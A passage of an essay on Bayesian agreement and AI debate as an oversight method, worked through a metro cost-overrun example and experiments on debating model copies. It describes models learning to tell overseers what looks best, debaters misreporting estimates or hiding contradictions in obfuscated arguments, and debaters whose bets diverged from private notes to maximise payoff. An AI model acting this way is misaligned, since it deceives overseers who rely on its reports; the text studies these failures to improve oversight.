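*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows how that can happen. Suppose an inspector marks the metro project red or green every week, forever. Alice expects 70% of the marks to be red if a large overrun is coming and 30% if not. Bob expects 75% and 25%. Each is 99% sure that their own figures are right to within one percentage point, and leaves a 1% chance that the marks are meaningless, in which case any share of red marks is equally likely.

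Alice starts with a one-third probability of an overrun, and Bob starts with two-thirds. Suppose that over the years 70% of the marks turn out red. Alice thinks this result is almost 5,000 times as probable if an overrun is coming, so she becomes nearly certain of one. Bob expected either 75% or 25%, so he concludes that the marks are probably meaningless and stays at two-thirds.

If 75% of the marks had been red, Bob would have become nearly certain and Alice would have stayed at one-third. So before the first mark, each is about 99% sure of learning the truth and about as sure that the other won't. Because both will have seen the same share of red, they will agree about future marks, as Blackwell and Dubins' theorem requires, but they will disagree about the overrun.

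Even very small doubts about how to read the evidence can prevent agreement. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for any model in which people are certain how to read it, there is some arbitrarily small doubt that would leave both almost sure of a lasting, substantial disagreement. Only some kinds of doubt have this effect. In one standard set-up, agreement survives if the probability of surprising frequencies falls off exponentially or faster, as it does in a bell curve, but is fragile if that probability falls off only like a fixed power of the distance from the expected frequency. Even where agreement eventually fails, the two people's opinions can be very close for a long time before that.

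Discounting surprising evidence can be reasonable. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a university president who hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three articles there would be a good reason to promote the author, but 2,000 would make her start to doubt what she had heard about the journal. They also observe that an economist who believes peers have little influence on people is more likely to distrust a study that finds a large influence.

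The judges in the table didn't have this problem because everyone agreed on a likelihood ratio of 3. In a real debate, the railway-minded judge might hear that the control software is late and reply that software teams always report delays. Her prior would then affect how she reads the evidence as well as where she starts.

### A trivial claim and a strong one

The claim that only the judge's prior can settle a dispute about priors has a trivial reading and a strong one. On the trivial reading, the judge gives the verdict, so it depends on her beliefs, including her prior. This is true of any procedure in which someone makes the decision.

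Evidence can correct a judge's mistaken prior when there is plenty of it and everyone agrees how to read it, as the ratio of 81 shows. The strong claim that nothing can correct a mistaken prior is more plausible for the metro, where the evidence is limited and both debaters have already disclosed all of it. Even there, the judge could check how well each reference class has predicted past projects, ask the debaters what they actually think, or use debate to examine her prior.

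### Scoring reference classes on past cases

The judge who favors railways as the comparison may still think software could be the right one. Suppose she gives the software class a one-in-six chance of being right. Her prior for a large overrun is then (5/6 × 10%) + (1/6 × 40%) = 15%, the same as the debaters'. The evidence from the surveys and contracts raises this to 35%, and she says no.

Now one debater produces the records of six finished driverless lines, three of which overran by more than half.

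1. If the software class is right, each line had a 40% chance of such an overrun. The probability of this particular record is 0.4³ × 0.6³, or about 0.0138.
2. If the railway class is right, each line had a 10% chance, and the probability is 0.1³ × 0.9³, or about 0.0007.
3. The likelihood ratio is about 19 in favour of software. Her odds on software rise from 1 to 5 to about 19 to 5, a probability of 79%.
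4. Her prior for the new line becomes 21% of 10% plus 79% of 40%, which is 34%.
5. The surveys and contracts now take her to 60%, and she says yes.

So past cases can correct a prior for a project that hasn't been built yet. They would persuade any judge to say yes if she had given software at least slightly more than a 5% chance of being the right comparison. A judge who was certain that railways were the right comparison would stay at 10% despite the past cases, rise to 25% because of the surveys and contracts, and say no.

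*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) makes a similar distinction between judges. A biased judge who is willing to adjust once somebody reveals the bias could produce unbiased debates, while one who gladly accepts whatever supports her bias could produce debates more biased than she is. The essay suggests that debate amplifies a judge's strengths or weaknesses, so debate may work only above some threshold of ability, though the essay presents this threshold as an intuition.

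The other debater might object to the choice of cases, saying that automated airport shuttles are driverless lines too and that none of the last six overran by more than half. Those six cases favour the railway class by a factor of about 11. With all twelve cases, the judge's probability that software is the right comparison falls to 25%, and her prior for the metro is 17%. The surveys and contracts raise that only to 39%, so she again answers no.

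The judge therefore has to decide whether a shuttle between two terminals is enough like a city metro to count, which is another question about reference classes. It may be easier than the original one. If shuttles and earlier metros had similar records, she wouldn't need to answer it. But when their records differ, as they do here, the verdict depends on how similar she thinks shuttles and metros are.

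### Treating the debaters as expert witnesses

After the debate, the software-minded judge's estimate is 67%, while both debaters' private estimates are 35%. She could ask another copy of the model, one with no side to defend, and treat its estimate as expert testimony. She has already read the documents, so the copy's estimate gives her no new information about them. But the copy may have learned from accounts of thousands of building projects during training, and its prior might summarize them better than hers does.

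How far she should move depends on the model's record. Suppose that half of the many projects it has assessed overran by more than 50%, and that it was well calibrated, so 35% of the projects it rated at 35% overran by that much. A 35% rating was then about 0.54 (35/65) times as common among projects that overran by that much as among those that didn't.

If she multiplies her current odds of 2 to 1 by 0.54, she ends at 52% and still says yes, but this counts the surveys twice, because her 67% and the model's 35% both already include them. If she applies the factor to her original 40% instead, she ends at 26%. If she thinks the model already has all the information she has, she should adopt its 35%. In the last two cases she says no, so testimony can overturn a verdict that her prior would have produced.

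The same estimate would mean something different if the model had a different record. Suppose only 10% of the projects it had assessed overran by more than half. A calibrated rating of 35% would then be evidence of an overrun, because it would be about five times as common among projects that overran by that much as among the rest. It would raise the judge's probability from her original 40% to 76%. Unless she defers to the model completely, she has to decide which record to use, which again means choosing between railways and software.

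A second copy that also says 35% adds little, since it may share the first one's mistakes.

The judge also needs a reason to think the estimate is honest. The logarithmic score that Barnes and Christiano used would provide one. So would a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the estimate and the outcome, counting an overrun as 1 and no overrun as 0. If a model believes *p* and reports *r*, its expected penalty is

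*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The first part doesn't depend on the report and the second is smallest when *r* = *p*, so honesty is the best policy.

But this works only if the model gains nothing else from the number it reports. If it believes the probability is 35% but reports 50%, its expected penalty rises by only 0.0225. A debater arguing for an overrun would accept that penalty for a better chance of a win worth 1. The city should therefore collect the estimate before assigning sides and keep the verdict out of its score.

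The score also has to use real outcomes. If the city used the judge's verdict instead, the model would learn to predict the judge, as the estimator does in prover-estimator debate. Training on finished projects avoids this, as long as the model doesn't already know how they turned out. The judge must then assume that a model that is accurate and honest about those projects will also be accurate and honest about a line whose cost nobody will know for years.

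### Learning the prior

Christiano proposed a method called learning the prior in 2020, partly because he was worried about that assumption. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later account of the method and its difficulties, explains the worry. A model trained on answers that people can check may learn to predict accurately, or it may learn to say whatever will look best to its overseers. The two policies can give the same answers wherever people can check, and the second may be simpler to learn.

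Christiano blamed this partly on the network's prior. A neural network's design and training shape how it generalises beyond its training data, and this way of generalising acts like a prior that needn't resemble any person's. His method aims for the predictions a person would make if she could learn from far more data than anyone can read. For the metro, it would work roughly as follows.

1. Propose several background accounts of how projects turn out. One account, Z, might treat driverless lines as railways, and another might treat them as software projects.
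2. Ask a person how plausible each account is before she sees the data. Her answer is Prior(Z).
3. Show her past projects one at a time. For each project *x*, ask how probable each possible outcome *y* would be if Z were true. This gives P(*y* | *x*, Z).
4. Choose the account with the highest value of log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, Z), where the sum covers what actually happened in all the past projects.
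5. Have people use that account to forecast a random sample of new projects, and train a network to imitate them on the rest.

Steps 2 and 3 would involve too many questions for the person to answer them all, so networks would also learn to imitate her answers there. These networks only have to answer questions like the ones she has answered, and never have to generalize from past projects to new ones in their own way.

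Step 4 is Bayes' rule in logarithms. For the judge who gave software a one-in-six chance and then saw six driverless lines, the railway account scores −0.18 − 7.22 = −7.41 and the software account scores −1.79 − 4.28 = −6.07, so the software account wins. Choosing a single winner discards the remaining doubt, so she would use a prior of 40% for the metro instead of the 34% she got by weighing both accounts. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano had wanted to keep the full range of uncertainty, but the concrete versions of the method all seem to pick one best account.

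A few pages of background would limit the method to roughly human performance. Doing better might require background as long as a library, and Christiano suggests using debate to handle a text of that length. Two models could argue over what to predict for the metro if everything in the text were true, each quoting the few passages that matter. He also considered amplification, in which copies of an AI assistant help a person by answering smaller parts of a question.

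Debate seems less suited to judging whether the library as a whole is plausible. Suppose it contains 1,000 statements, each 99% likely to be true. The chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000 if they are independent, but 99% if they all amount to the same statement. The person has to know how the statements depend on one another, but she can consider only a few at a time.

Irving, Shah and Hubinger discussed this problem in 2022. One hope was that each statement might depend on only a few others. Irving's counterexample starts with a sentence about huskies looking like wolves and changes it in small steps until it is about ripe tomatoes being red. Each version is closely related to many other statements, and there is no clear point at which to separate the huskies from the tomatoes.

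Judging small groups of statements, another hoped-for method, doesn't always give a person enough information to calculate the plausibility of the whole. *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows this with a four-sided die. Any two of the events "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4" occur together with probability 1/4, and so do all three. If the last event is "2 or 3" instead, any two still occur together with probability 1/4, but all three never occur together.

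An account of the metro could have the same flaw. It might state in different places that the tunnels will cost more than the software, the software more than the stations, and the stations more than the tunnels. Any two of these statements could be true together, but not all three. A dishonest debater could defend the account by discussing only two of them at a time.

An honest opponent could expose that contradiction by quoting all three statements. If the contradiction were spread over thousands of statements, the opponent might not find it. The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described pose a similar problem. Shah suggested that researchers would need a way to block such arguments where the shortcut fails. Irving wanted to understand the failures well enough to know what safety margin to add.

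Christiano later became less hopeful about very long accounts. About a year after his proposal, he wrote that the account would probably have to reflect the structure of the trained network itself. If so, the person would be trying to judge something like the network's weights, and the method would depend on interpretability research, which tries to make what a network has learned understandable to people.

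Even if all this worked, a person would still supply Prior(Z), either directly or by judging the last small claim in a debate about it. But the method makes her prior matter less where past outcomes can correct it. Data from six driverless lines favoured software by a factor of 19, and data from sixty lines with the same proportion of overruns would favour it by about six trillion.

But two accounts can fit every past project equally well and differ only about the new one. One might be that driverless metros will keep overrunning, and the other that a new kind of control software has solved the problem. No past project used that software, so the sum in step 4 is the same for both. The person's choice between them therefore depends entirely on how plausible they find each one.

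### Asking where the verdict turns

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that when a question depends on a disagreement between people, an AI system could choose an action that is reasonable whoever is right, or return the question to people for further deliberation. The essay treats delay as a usually safe fallback, though not always the best choice.

For the metro, the debaters could report that the answer is yes for priors above 25% and no for priors below it. The city could then hold back a reserve, or commission the control software first and see whether it runs late. A debater who expects to win has no reason to volunteer such a report, so the city would have to make the debate about where the answer changes. That threshold depends on the likelihood ratio, which the debaters can argue about by citing the surveys and contracts, without first settling whether a driverless metro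 is a railway or a software project.

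## Whether copies of a language model have a common prior

The last few examples assumed that both debaters had a prior of 15%, which the surveys and contracts raised to 35%. Real copies of a model have identical weights, but it isn't obvious what prior, if any, those weights give them.

### Three candidates for a model's prior

In his draft essay *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, Konigsberg treats a model's weights as the nearest thing it has to a prior. He points out that the training data can't be the prior, because two models trained on the same text from different random starting numbers end up with different weights. Two copies of one model have the same weights, so they assign the same probability to each possible reply to a given text.

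But the weights only determine which words are likely to follow a piece of text. The model gives a probability of an overrun on the metro only when somebody supplies a text and asks for one. If the text contains the surveys and contracts but no side to defend, the answer is the model's neutral estimate. If the text also tells a copy to argue for an overrun, and somebody then asks it privately how likely an overrun is, the answer is that copy's estimate in its role.

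*Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) sets out the usual formal version of Aumann's theorem, in which the agents' partitions may differ but their priors must be the same. Copies of a language model meet this condition only if a single probability distribution accounts for all their estimates, given the text each has read, and identical weights do not guarantee that.

Copies of a language model have identical weights, so they respond alike to identical text, but this doesn't guarantee that they have a common prior. A program could answer 60% whenever its prompt contains the word "yes" and 20% whenever it contains "no". Its copies would be identical, but their answers wouldn't follow from any sensible prior about the question.

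### Assigning sides with a coin

Suppose the city flips a coin to decide which copy argues for an overrun. The coin has nothing to do with the metro, so learning its side shouldn't change a copy's estimate:

P(overrun | documents, argue yes) = P(overrun | documents) = P(overrun | documents, argue no)

The role-independence test requires that if the neutral estimate is 35%, both copies still privately answer 35% after they receive their roles. The neutral estimate should come from a copy that knows there will be a debate but not which side it will defend. This matters because the debate itself might be evidence, since cities seldom hold debates about questions that are already settled.

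A weaker test allows a copy to treat the coin as relevant. The coin assigns each side with a 50% chance, so by the laws of probability the estimates in the two roles must average to the neutral one. Suppose the copy arguing for an overrun privately answers 60% and its opponent answers 20%. Their average is 40%, which differs from the neutral estimate, so these answers fail even the weaker test.

Estimates of 50% and 20% average to 35%, so they pass the test. But a copy that gave these answers would be treating its assigned role as evidence about the overrun. Moving from 35% to 50% requires a likelihood ratio of about 1.86, as if the coin assigned the copy the "yes" side 71% of the time when an overrun was coming and 38% of the time when it wasn't.

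The two copies wouldn't have a common prior either. Whichever copy has to argue "yes" puts the chance that the metro overruns at 50%, and its opponent puts it at 20%. The first would pay the second 35 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if the metro overruns, and each would expect to gain 15 cents however the coin lands. If both copies know how roles affect their estimates, it is common knowledge that both expect to gain, so by Samet's betting test they have no common prior. Their priors differ because one copy treats heads as a sign of an overrun and the other treats tails as one.

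Hanson's argument that a difference in priors needs a special origin is easier to apply to copies than to people. The copies would have swapped estimates if the coin had landed the other way, and they can judge that swap from their earlier, neutral estimate. So a copy at 60% has no reason to think its estimate was better formed than its opponent's 20%.

### What can make copies disagree

A role prompt may change a copy's estimate, in which case the copies fail the role-independence test. It may instead change only what the copy says. The copies may then still share a prior, but their speeches don't make their posteriors common knowledge.

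Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tried to separate these effects in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five general types from the past. To see what the model represented as true, they used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations. When the model was only prompted to play a character, it identified itself as that character every time. But false claims that the character would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that an ether carries light, still scored close to other false claims on the probe.

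The results from Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that a copy told to argue for an overrun might represent the evidence much as it did before the instruction. This support is indirect because they studied settled facts and historical characters, not forecasts and debating sides. Judging a metro forecast also takes many intermediate steps, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes of this type are reliable mainly for recalled facts and break down when judging a statement requires such steps.

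Two copies of a language model can give different probabilities even when their prompts are identical, because their answers are sampled at random. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) models a language model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability. Suppose that in five samples out of six the model treats the metro as a railway and starts from 10%, and in the other it treats the metro as a software project and starts from 40%. A Bayesian with this mixture as a prior would start from its average, 15%, but one copy may answer 10% and the other 40%, even though both have the same mixture. This breaks the premise that agents update by conditioning, because an ideal Bayesian's probability wouldn't depend on an irrelevant random draw.

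Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how much of this variation arises while a model reasons. For 30 cases in each of three subject areas, they sampled five separate passages of reasoning per case and asked for a probability five times after each passage. Typically, about half the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the passages.

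This affects how to measure a neutral estimate. If half the variance in answers comes from the reasoning, averaging five answers given after the same passage of reasoning leaves 60% of the variance of a single answer, while averaging five answers that each follow a fresh passage leaves 20%. A role-independence test therefore needs many fresh passages of reasoning in each role, because otherwise the effect of an unusual passage could be mistaken for an effect of the role.

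Private searches can produce the kind of disagreement Aumann's theorem describes. If one copy finds the accounts of an earlier driverless line, it has evidence the other lacks. The copies can then disagree despite sharing a prior, because their posteriors aren't yet common knowledge. Private notes on documents both copies have read are different because they add reasoning but no new facts.

A copy may also react to things in its context that aren't evidence. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted 72.7% of the time when persuasion relied on information and 65.7% of the time when it relied on empathy. An appeal to empathy is rarely evidence about construction costs, so a copy that changed its forecast because of one would not be updating by Bayes' rule.

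Separate fine-tuning changes the weights, so the debaters are no longer copies and needn't have the same prior. How much changes depends on the training. Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama 300 examples of a character's answers, then used a probe to score the character's false beliefs. The scores moved only 5% of the way from the probe's average for false statements to its average for true ones. When a user asked whether the model was sure, the model defended the false beliefs 14% of the time.

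A more intensive method trained the model on a written account of the character's outlook and on reflections in the character's voice. This produced a shift of 12%, and the model defended the false beliefs 62% of the time. A debater trained only to attack could change similarly. In the DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the same weights for both roles, so separate fine-tuning couldn't make their priors differ.

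Copies may also fail to work out what their evidence implies, whereas Aumann's theorem assumes that agents always do this perfectly. Two copies with the same prior and documents violate the theorem's assumption of Bayesian updating if they stop at different points in a long calculation.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (*From Prompts to Posteriors*, 2026) tested how well language models update a prior, using invented proteins. They gave models a prior over eight kinds of protein, the rules linking each kind to the results of experiments, and up to six results. Without a reasoning mode, the models' posteriors were far from the correct ones. With it, recent models' posteriors were almost exactly right when the problem had an exact solution. On harder problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but couldn't run one, and sometimes made up the output. Once it could run code, it came close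 to the correct posteriors.

### Konigsberg's argument that models have no beliefs

Konigsberg considers three explanations for why language models diverge. They might have different priors, reason imperfectly, or have no beliefs. He accepts that the first two describe something real, but thinks the absence of beliefs is the fundamental reason Aumann's theorem doesn't apply.

Aumann's theorem treats beliefs as probabilities for states of the world, but a language model assigns probabilities to strings of words. Konigsberg notes that a model may output "there is a 70% chance of rain" because that sentence is a likely continuation of the prompt, without having assigned 0.7 to rain. He also denies that a model revises its beliefs during a debate, since it just receives a longer input when the opponent speaks and computes a new output. He further argues that beliefs belong to a subject who acts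 on them and has a stake in the outcome.

Konigsberg also argues that two copies with the same prompt have the same information, because they have the same documents and the same training. If their answers differ, the cause is sampling. He calls this pseudo-disagreement and argues that it is evidence about the model but not about the world. He reserves "genuine disagreement" for differences that come from different evidence, so the term doesn't cover every difference between two agents' probabilities.

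Konigsberg also argues that AI debaters oppose each other because they are instructed to, unlike people who disagree because they have interpreted the evidence differently. He still thinks debate may raise considerations that a single answer would miss. His essay is unfinished. He states its main propositions informally, and all the citations need checking, according to a note above the references.

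His requirements for belief are stricter than the theorem's. Aumann's proof uses a prior, partitions and a rule for calculating posteriors, so it would apply to two calculators that conditioned the same distribution on different inputs. Memory isn't essential, because a Bayesian who recalculated everything from the original prior after each speech would reach the same posterior as one who revised the previous posterior. Collina and colleagues' agreement result doesn't even require Bayesian updating, since it covers any two predictors whose forecasts are suitably calibrated.

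Applying Aumann's theorem to a model depends more on whether the model's numbers behave like conditional probabilities about the world than on whether it has beliefs in the full sense.

### Whether a stated probability is more than a likely sentence

A model's stated probability, such as "35%", might be only a plausible string of words, in which case it should predict little about what the model does when the same uncertainty arises in another form. Smolin and Wilder tested this by asking each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each subject area. The subject areas were screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet at given odds.

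Researchers inferred a single number from some of a model's answers, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and tried to use it to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, this number ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models often chose differently when the same decision was presented as a bet instead of a trade-off between two kinds of error, but the strongest model mostly didn't.

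These results make it hard to dismiss a capable model's estimate as just text that was likely to come next. But they don't show that its estimates satisfy the laws of probability. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that someone can sincerely hold and act on beliefs that don't form a valid probability distribution.

Some evidence supports Konigsberg. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a game of twenty questions in which a model secretly chooses an object and should keep it in mind. The model's internal choice can change even while its answers remain consistent. This is evidence against a persistent inner state, but an arbitrary secret is a hard test because the game's transcript doesn't record which object the model chose, whereas a copy can work out its metro forecast again from the documents.

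Konigsberg also considers the objection that models represent truth internally. He replies that a thermometer tracks temperature without believing it is cold, and that a model's output need not reflect what the model represents internally. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that not all models have a consistent internal direction separating true from false statements, although the representation was stronger in more capable models.

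The role-playing results also partly support him, since what the model said in character often differed from what the probe detected. But the model was more likely to defend statements with higher probe scores. The chance rose from about 7% at one standard deviation below the average score to about 27% at one above.

### Whether the numbers fit one distribution

Averaging over a coin flip is a special case of the law of total probability, which applies to any uncertain fact. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven recent models obey this law. In one kind of problem, a source reports that a claim is true, and its past reports give some indication of whether it is careful or careless. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation:

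P(claim) = P(careful) × P(claim | careful) + P(careless) × P(claim | careless)

Across several kinds of problem, the left- and right-hand sides differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Since the answers came from separate conversations, copies of these models behaved almost as if they shared one distribution, at least on short problems that included all the relevant records.

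Other models were less consistent. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to distinguish random variation from inconsistencies that persisted across wordings. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had substantial persistent inconsistencies, which averaging more samples wouldn't remove. On the hardest problems, which described the evidence in words and linked several claims together, the average mismatch was large enough to turn 50% into 65% for Gemini and 69% for Haiku.

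Filbry and colleagues found more inconsistency when they asked about real future events. They looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts them. Suppose one copy gives a 60% chance that the metro will overrun by more than half, and another gives a 50% chance that it won't. Someone could sell each copy a ticket on its outcome, for a total of $1.10, and exactly one ticket would pay a dollar.

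When each question was asked in a separate conversation, the answers allowed a Dutch book in over half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and probability law. When the related questions were asked in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The models could apply the rules of probability when they could see their earlier answers, but separate copies didn't reliably give consistent answers.

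Debaters form their private estimates separately, so the higher rates apply. The metro question is also more like a forecast of a real event than like one of Potash's self-contained problems. But Filbry and colleagues tested older or smaller models, and they counted inconsistencies, whereas Potash measured their size. The best current models might do better on the same forecasts. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) had already found that the updates of larger and more capable models were more consistent with Bayes' rule.

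### Reasoning as private information

Konigsberg's argument about information assumes that two copies with the same documents know the same things. This would be true of ideal reasoners, who see everything the documents imply. But when computing time is limited, the result of a calculation can be as informative as a new document. If two copies check different pages of a thousand-page cost estimate, one may find an error that the other misses, even though both have the whole estimate.

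Aumann's model can include what the copies learn by calculating if its states also specify the results of calculations they haven't yet done. Each copy's partition then depends on which calculations it has completed. The theorem would apply if the copies had a common prior over the possible results and updated correctly on what they found.

For example, suppose a model answers a certain type of yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right. If one copy answers "yes", the probability that "yes" is correct is 70%. If the copies' errors are independent, a "yes" from a second copy raises that probability to 84%, while a "no" lowers it to 50%.

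Now suppose that half the time the second copy follows the same reasoning as the first, including any mistake. A second "yes" then raises the probability only to 75%. A "no" still lowers it to 50%, because a copy that reached the opposite answer can't have followed the same reasoning. So shared errors make agreement less informative, but in this example disagreement is as informative as before.

Konigsberg accepts that divergence between copies of a model can indicate a difficult or ambiguous question. If we know how often the model is right, evidence that a question is difficult also affects how likely its answer is to be correct. Divergence can therefore give us a reason to change our minds about the world, which contradicts Konigsberg's claim that it gives us none.

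Experiments support this view but also show that copies share many errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight answers to each problem from several models. On one set of mathematics problems, choosing the most common answer instead of a single sample removed about a quarter of the errors. The extra samples therefore carried some information about which answer was right.

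Althoubi also compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, leaving the weights unchanged. On the same mathematics problems, reasoning made the models more accurate, but two wrong answers from the same model also matched more often. The rate rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger one. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) likewise found that repeated samples often agreed on a wrong answer, and more often in larger models.

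*From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that refine a passage over several steps instead of writing it word by word. Each 0.1 rise in agreement across runs, on a 0-to-1 scale, was associated with about 39% higher odds of a correct answer. But the models also gave highly consistent wrong answers to 78 questions, nearly all of them unanimous across 20 runs. These results are only indirect evidence against Konigsberg, who limits his argument to models that write word by word.

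Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, a proposal for recording how AI systems reach conclusions, use a formula for the effective size of a panel whose members share errors. If *n* copies have an average error correlation of ρ, they count as roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent members. With a correlation of 0.8, ten copies are worth only about 1.2. Chang and Chang regard applying Aumann's theorem to debates between language models as "a modeling assumption, not a theorem", because copies only approximate the common-prior setting. They would treat agreement between such models as close to uninformative unless new evidence, outside checks and stable results under changes such as speaking order support it.

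Private reasoning is most useful when there is something to calculate or check. If one copy finds an arithmetic error in the metro's cost estimate, the other can verify it, and both should update. When one copy happens to compare the line with railways and the other with software projects, that difference is evidence about the metro only if the model's choice of comparison tends to correlate with how projects turn out. The city could test this by giving many neutral copies the plans of finished projects whose results they don't know, and checking whether the projects they most often compared with software had larger overruns.

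## Experiments on debating copies, 2025 and 2026

If two agents share a prior, it can't be common knowledge between them that each expects to win the same debate. Prasad and Nguyen came close to testing this by having copies of a model debate each other and bet on their own success.

### Copies bet on winning

The experiment used ten models from five developers, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They debated six policy proposals. One would make the G20 countries join a single carbon trading market, and another would limit the voting power of any one shareholder in a large social media company.

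In each debate, both sides gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. The debaters wrote each round's speeches at the same time, so neither saw the other's until the next round. After every speech, each debater placed a bet from 0 to 100 on how likely it was to win and explained the bet in private notes.

Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four conditions. In one condition, different models debated each other, and in the other three, each model debated a copy of itself and was told so in the prompt.

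| Condition | Average opening bet | Average rebuttal bet | Average closing bet | Debates ending with both bets above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies, private bets | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies told their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies, bets shown to both sides | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Exactly one side can win, so the two sides' chances must add up to 100%. When the copies bet privately, their bets added up to 128% on average after the opening speeches and 150% after the closing speeches. In 95% of these debates, both copies made final bets above 50%.

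Private information doesn't easily explain an average opening bet of 64%. Each copy has read only its own speech when it makes that bet, so in a particular debate both might have good reason to think they wrote a strong one. But under a common prior, these debates must be balanced by others in which the speeches turn out worse than expected. Before the speeches are written, a debater's expected bet equals its prior chance of winning. If the copy defending the motion has a prior chance of 40%, its bets should average 40% and its opponent's 60%. The average over both sides is then 50%, as it would be for any other prior. Sincere bets by Bayesians with a common prior could average 64% only if their speeches kept turning out better than that prior predicted.

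The example also shows why it may be wrong to tell each copy that its chance of winning is exactly 50%. Equally skilled debaters don't have equal chances if one side of the motion is easier to defend. When a panel of six AI judges ruled on the debates between different models, the side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the debates, although the judges were unanimous in only 38.3%.

The models' starting points in that condition also varied widely around the opening average of 50.0%. Gemini 2.0 Flash started at 36% and Qwen-Max at 43%, while GPT-4o mini started at 57%. Gemini and Qwen-Max then rose to 54% and 62%, which accounts for half of the overall increase. The other eight models went from 52.6% to 56.9% on average, and two of them, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, finished where they had started, at about 50%.

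### When both copies see the bets

The condition with public bets comes closest to Aumann's premises. The copies have the same weights and know it, and each sees the other's stated chance of winning, much as Alice and Bob take turns announcing their posteriors. A copy that has bet 65% and sees that its opponent has also bet 65% should infer that the opponent may have evidence in its own favor, and lower its bet. Instead, the two bets added up to 127% after the opening speeches and 148% after the closing ones. In every round, the average public bet was within about one percentage point of the average private bet.

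So at least one of Aumann's premises fails here, but the experiment doesn't show which. The copies may lack a common prior, update badly, or place bets that don't match their beliefs.

There is some direct evidence that the bets weren't always sincere. Prasad and Nguyen had another model compare each bet with the debater's private notes. When the notes included a number, 20.4% of the public bets didn't match it, usually because the bet was higher. When copies bet in private, 17.6% of the bets didn't match. One debater predicted that its copy would bet a lot and concluded, "so I should bet the maximum amount to get the max dividend".

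The betting rules may have encouraged this. According to the instructions for the model that checked the notes, each debater started with 100 tokens. A winner received its own bet plus its opponent's, and a loser forfeited its bet. Suppose a debater has a chance *p* of winning, bets *b*, and expects its opponent to bet *c*. If a winner gains both amounts, the debater's expected gain is

*p*(*b* + *c*) − (1 − *p*)*b* = (2*p* − 1)*b* + *pc*

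The expected gain is largest when the debater bets everything if *p* is above 50% and nothing if *p* is below 50%. If "receiving its own bet" only means getting the stake back, the expected gain is *pc* − (1 − *p*)*b*, and the best bet is always zero. Under either reading, a debater has no reason to bet its actual probability, whereas a quadratic penalty would give it one.

It is also unclear whether the prompt in this condition included the 50% statement. The paper's tables list the condition as lacking it, but the prompt printed in the appendix includes it. The tables are probably right, since the bets closely resemble those of copies that never saw the statement. If the printed prompt is right, showing the bets to both sides removed almost all of the statement's effect on the opening bets.

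Other variations point to poor updating. Prasad and Nguyen told some models that they faced a highly skilled debater, though the opponent was again a copy. Their opening bets averaged 63.9%, almost the same as when the prompt described the opponent as equally competent. Asking each copy to consider why its opponent might win, which an ideal Bayesian would do unprompted, made more difference. The average bet then rose by only three points during the debate, from 67.0% to 70.1%, instead of eleven.

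Human debaters can be overconfident too. In an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen use for comparison, American college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average.

The copies bet on who would win, so even sincere bets would reveal little about whether they disagree on the motion. The experiment also didn't collect the copies' private opinions of the motion before and after assigning sides, so it doesn't test whether those opinions are independent of role.

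The copies also made their closing bets before reading each other's closing speeches, and had no later round to respond to those bets. The closing bets therefore never became common knowledge. No judge ruled on the debates between copies, so we can't compare the bets with results.

The experiment ran between February and May 2025, with models that are now old. Much newer models gave nearly consistent probabilities in Potash's tests, so copies of these newer models might bet differently.

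### Arguing for what a model believes

Testing whether sincerity makes a debater more convincing requires a record of what each debater believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded the beliefs of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The four models debated each other rather than copies of themselves.

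The researchers began with 300 subjective questions: 250 moral scenarios and 50 contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They treated a model's most common answer as its belief and kept only the 145 questions on which none of the four models changed sides when the question was reworded.

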